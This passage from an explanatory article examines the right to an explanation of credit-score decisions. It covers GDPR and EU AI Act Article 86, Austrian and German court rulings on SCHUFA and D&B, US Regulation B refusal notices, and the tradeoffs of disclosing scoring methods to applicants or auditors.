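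This makes the right harder to use. Someone who wants to correct a bad score before applying for a loan has no decision to point to. When a shop doesn't let a customer pay by invoice, the customer may not know that a score was the reason. German courts have also had to decide when a score determines the outcome. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred that the score was decisive from banks' letters and from the fact that companies pay for the scores.

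On the same day, the Austrian court ruled in another case that general economic statistics do not become a person's data just because a bureau uses them to calculate that person's score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court did not decide whether a bureau must disclose such statistics as part of an explanation. By similar reasoning, a baseline income of 50 might not be the applicant's personal data, even though an attribution of −20 is hard to interpret without it.

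### The EU AI Act and US refusal notices

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second route to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even when a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it doesn't require SHAP values or any other attribution.

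It is uncertain whether people can already use Article 86 against a lender. A 2026 regulation amended the Act. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including systems for credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for such systems.

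But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is one of the Act's remedies, not one of its technical duties for high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that the rules classifying its system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons.

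In the credit example, the lender could list missed payments and income in the notice without giving the values −80 and −20. It would not have to tell the applicant that two missed payments would have been acceptable. Such a notice could comply with Regulation B but fall short of what the Court of Justice requires. A lender may use SHAP values to select the reasons, but Regulation B does not require it to calculate or publish them.

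The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn its guidance on how these rules apply to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A second circular, 2023-03, warned them against relying on the reasons in the bureau's sample forms when those reasons didn't fit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Regulation B and its official interpretation are not on that list, so the duty to give specific reasons remains. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will still shape what regulators and courts expect of them.

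### The case for secrecy and the case against it

CK's experience is a good argument against secrecy. D&B said it had told her enough, and the City of Vienna agreed, even though the score she received contradicted the one that led to her being denied the contract. The Vienna court feared that if people can't check an explanation, companies could give them false information and the right to an explanation would become meaningless.

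Credit scores are also based on what similar people have done, so they can be wrong about someone who differs from the group. The Wiesbaden applicant had a clean record and had kept up with mortgage payments. Without an explanation, neither the applicant nor the bank could easily tell whether the low score reflected a real risk or a poor comparison with other people.

Credit bureaus reply that their weights are valuable. In 2020 the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse accepted SCHUFA's argument that disclosing its weights would damage an advantage it had built up over decades. The extraction attacks support this concern for simple models, though a rival with enough precise scores could copy such a model without explanations. The rival would still lack the bureau's records, of which SCHUFA has 943 million.

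In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score with 12 criteria and a published number of points for each, replacing a system that could draw on more than 250 factors. This weakened the case for keeping scoring methods secret. The Wiesbaden court saw little reason to protect the old method when the company had promised full openness about the new one. But SCHUFA may have designed the simpler score for publication, so publishing it doesn't prove that disclosing a more complex model would be harmless.

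Publishing the new score's points has not settled every complaint. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, examines complaints from March to May 2026. Some people could not find out why their scores had fallen and received only general replies. One person with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they don't show how common such problems are.

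Some complainants felt they had to avoid switching banks or phone companies to protect their scores. Lenders who fear gaming could see this as evidence that publishing criteria changes behaviour. If long-standing accounts predict repayment because careful people tend to keep them, they may predict it less well once everyone keeps accounts for the points. vzbv blames the criteria for penalising sensible choices, and people could not have challenged those criteria if SCHUFA had kept them secret.

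Protecting people's personal data is a stronger reason to limit disclosure than protecting the formula. CK might need other people's scores to check that D&B applied the same rule to everyone, but those people did nothing to give up their privacy.

### Telling auditors more than the public

One response is to give auditors fuller information than applicants or the public. The Court's procedure already does this when a company claims secrecy, because the data protection authority or court sees the disputed material first. Staff at these authorities are bound by professional secrecy. EU rules on trade-secret lawsuits, which the Vienna court considered as a model, let judges limit access to documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers.

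The applicant could receive the letter about missed payments, while an auditor received the credit model's formula, along with the records and scores of thousands of applicants. The auditor could then test whether postcode acts as a proxy for race, which no single letter would reveal. The lender would not have to publish its weights, and applicants would not see each other's data.

But the applicant then has to trust the auditor. The City of Vienna was satisfied with information from D&B that CK found inadequate, and the Hessian authority accepted explanations in 2020 that the Wiesbaden court rejected five years later. An authority may also lack the necessary skills, as the Vienna court did when it called in an expert. A dishonest lender can manipulate explanations, so the auditor also needs the model and real records, which someone could steal from the auditor.

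Companies also object that a bureau can't know beforehand how much of its method it will have to reveal, because the authority or court weighs each case separately. A judge may decide to give the whole method to the person suing.

An auditor also cannot replace the applicant. Suppose the lender had recorded three missed payments when there were only two. An auditor who checked the formula would find that it worked correctly, but the applicant would notice the mistake on reading the letter. Correcting it would raise the score to 600, enough for the loan.
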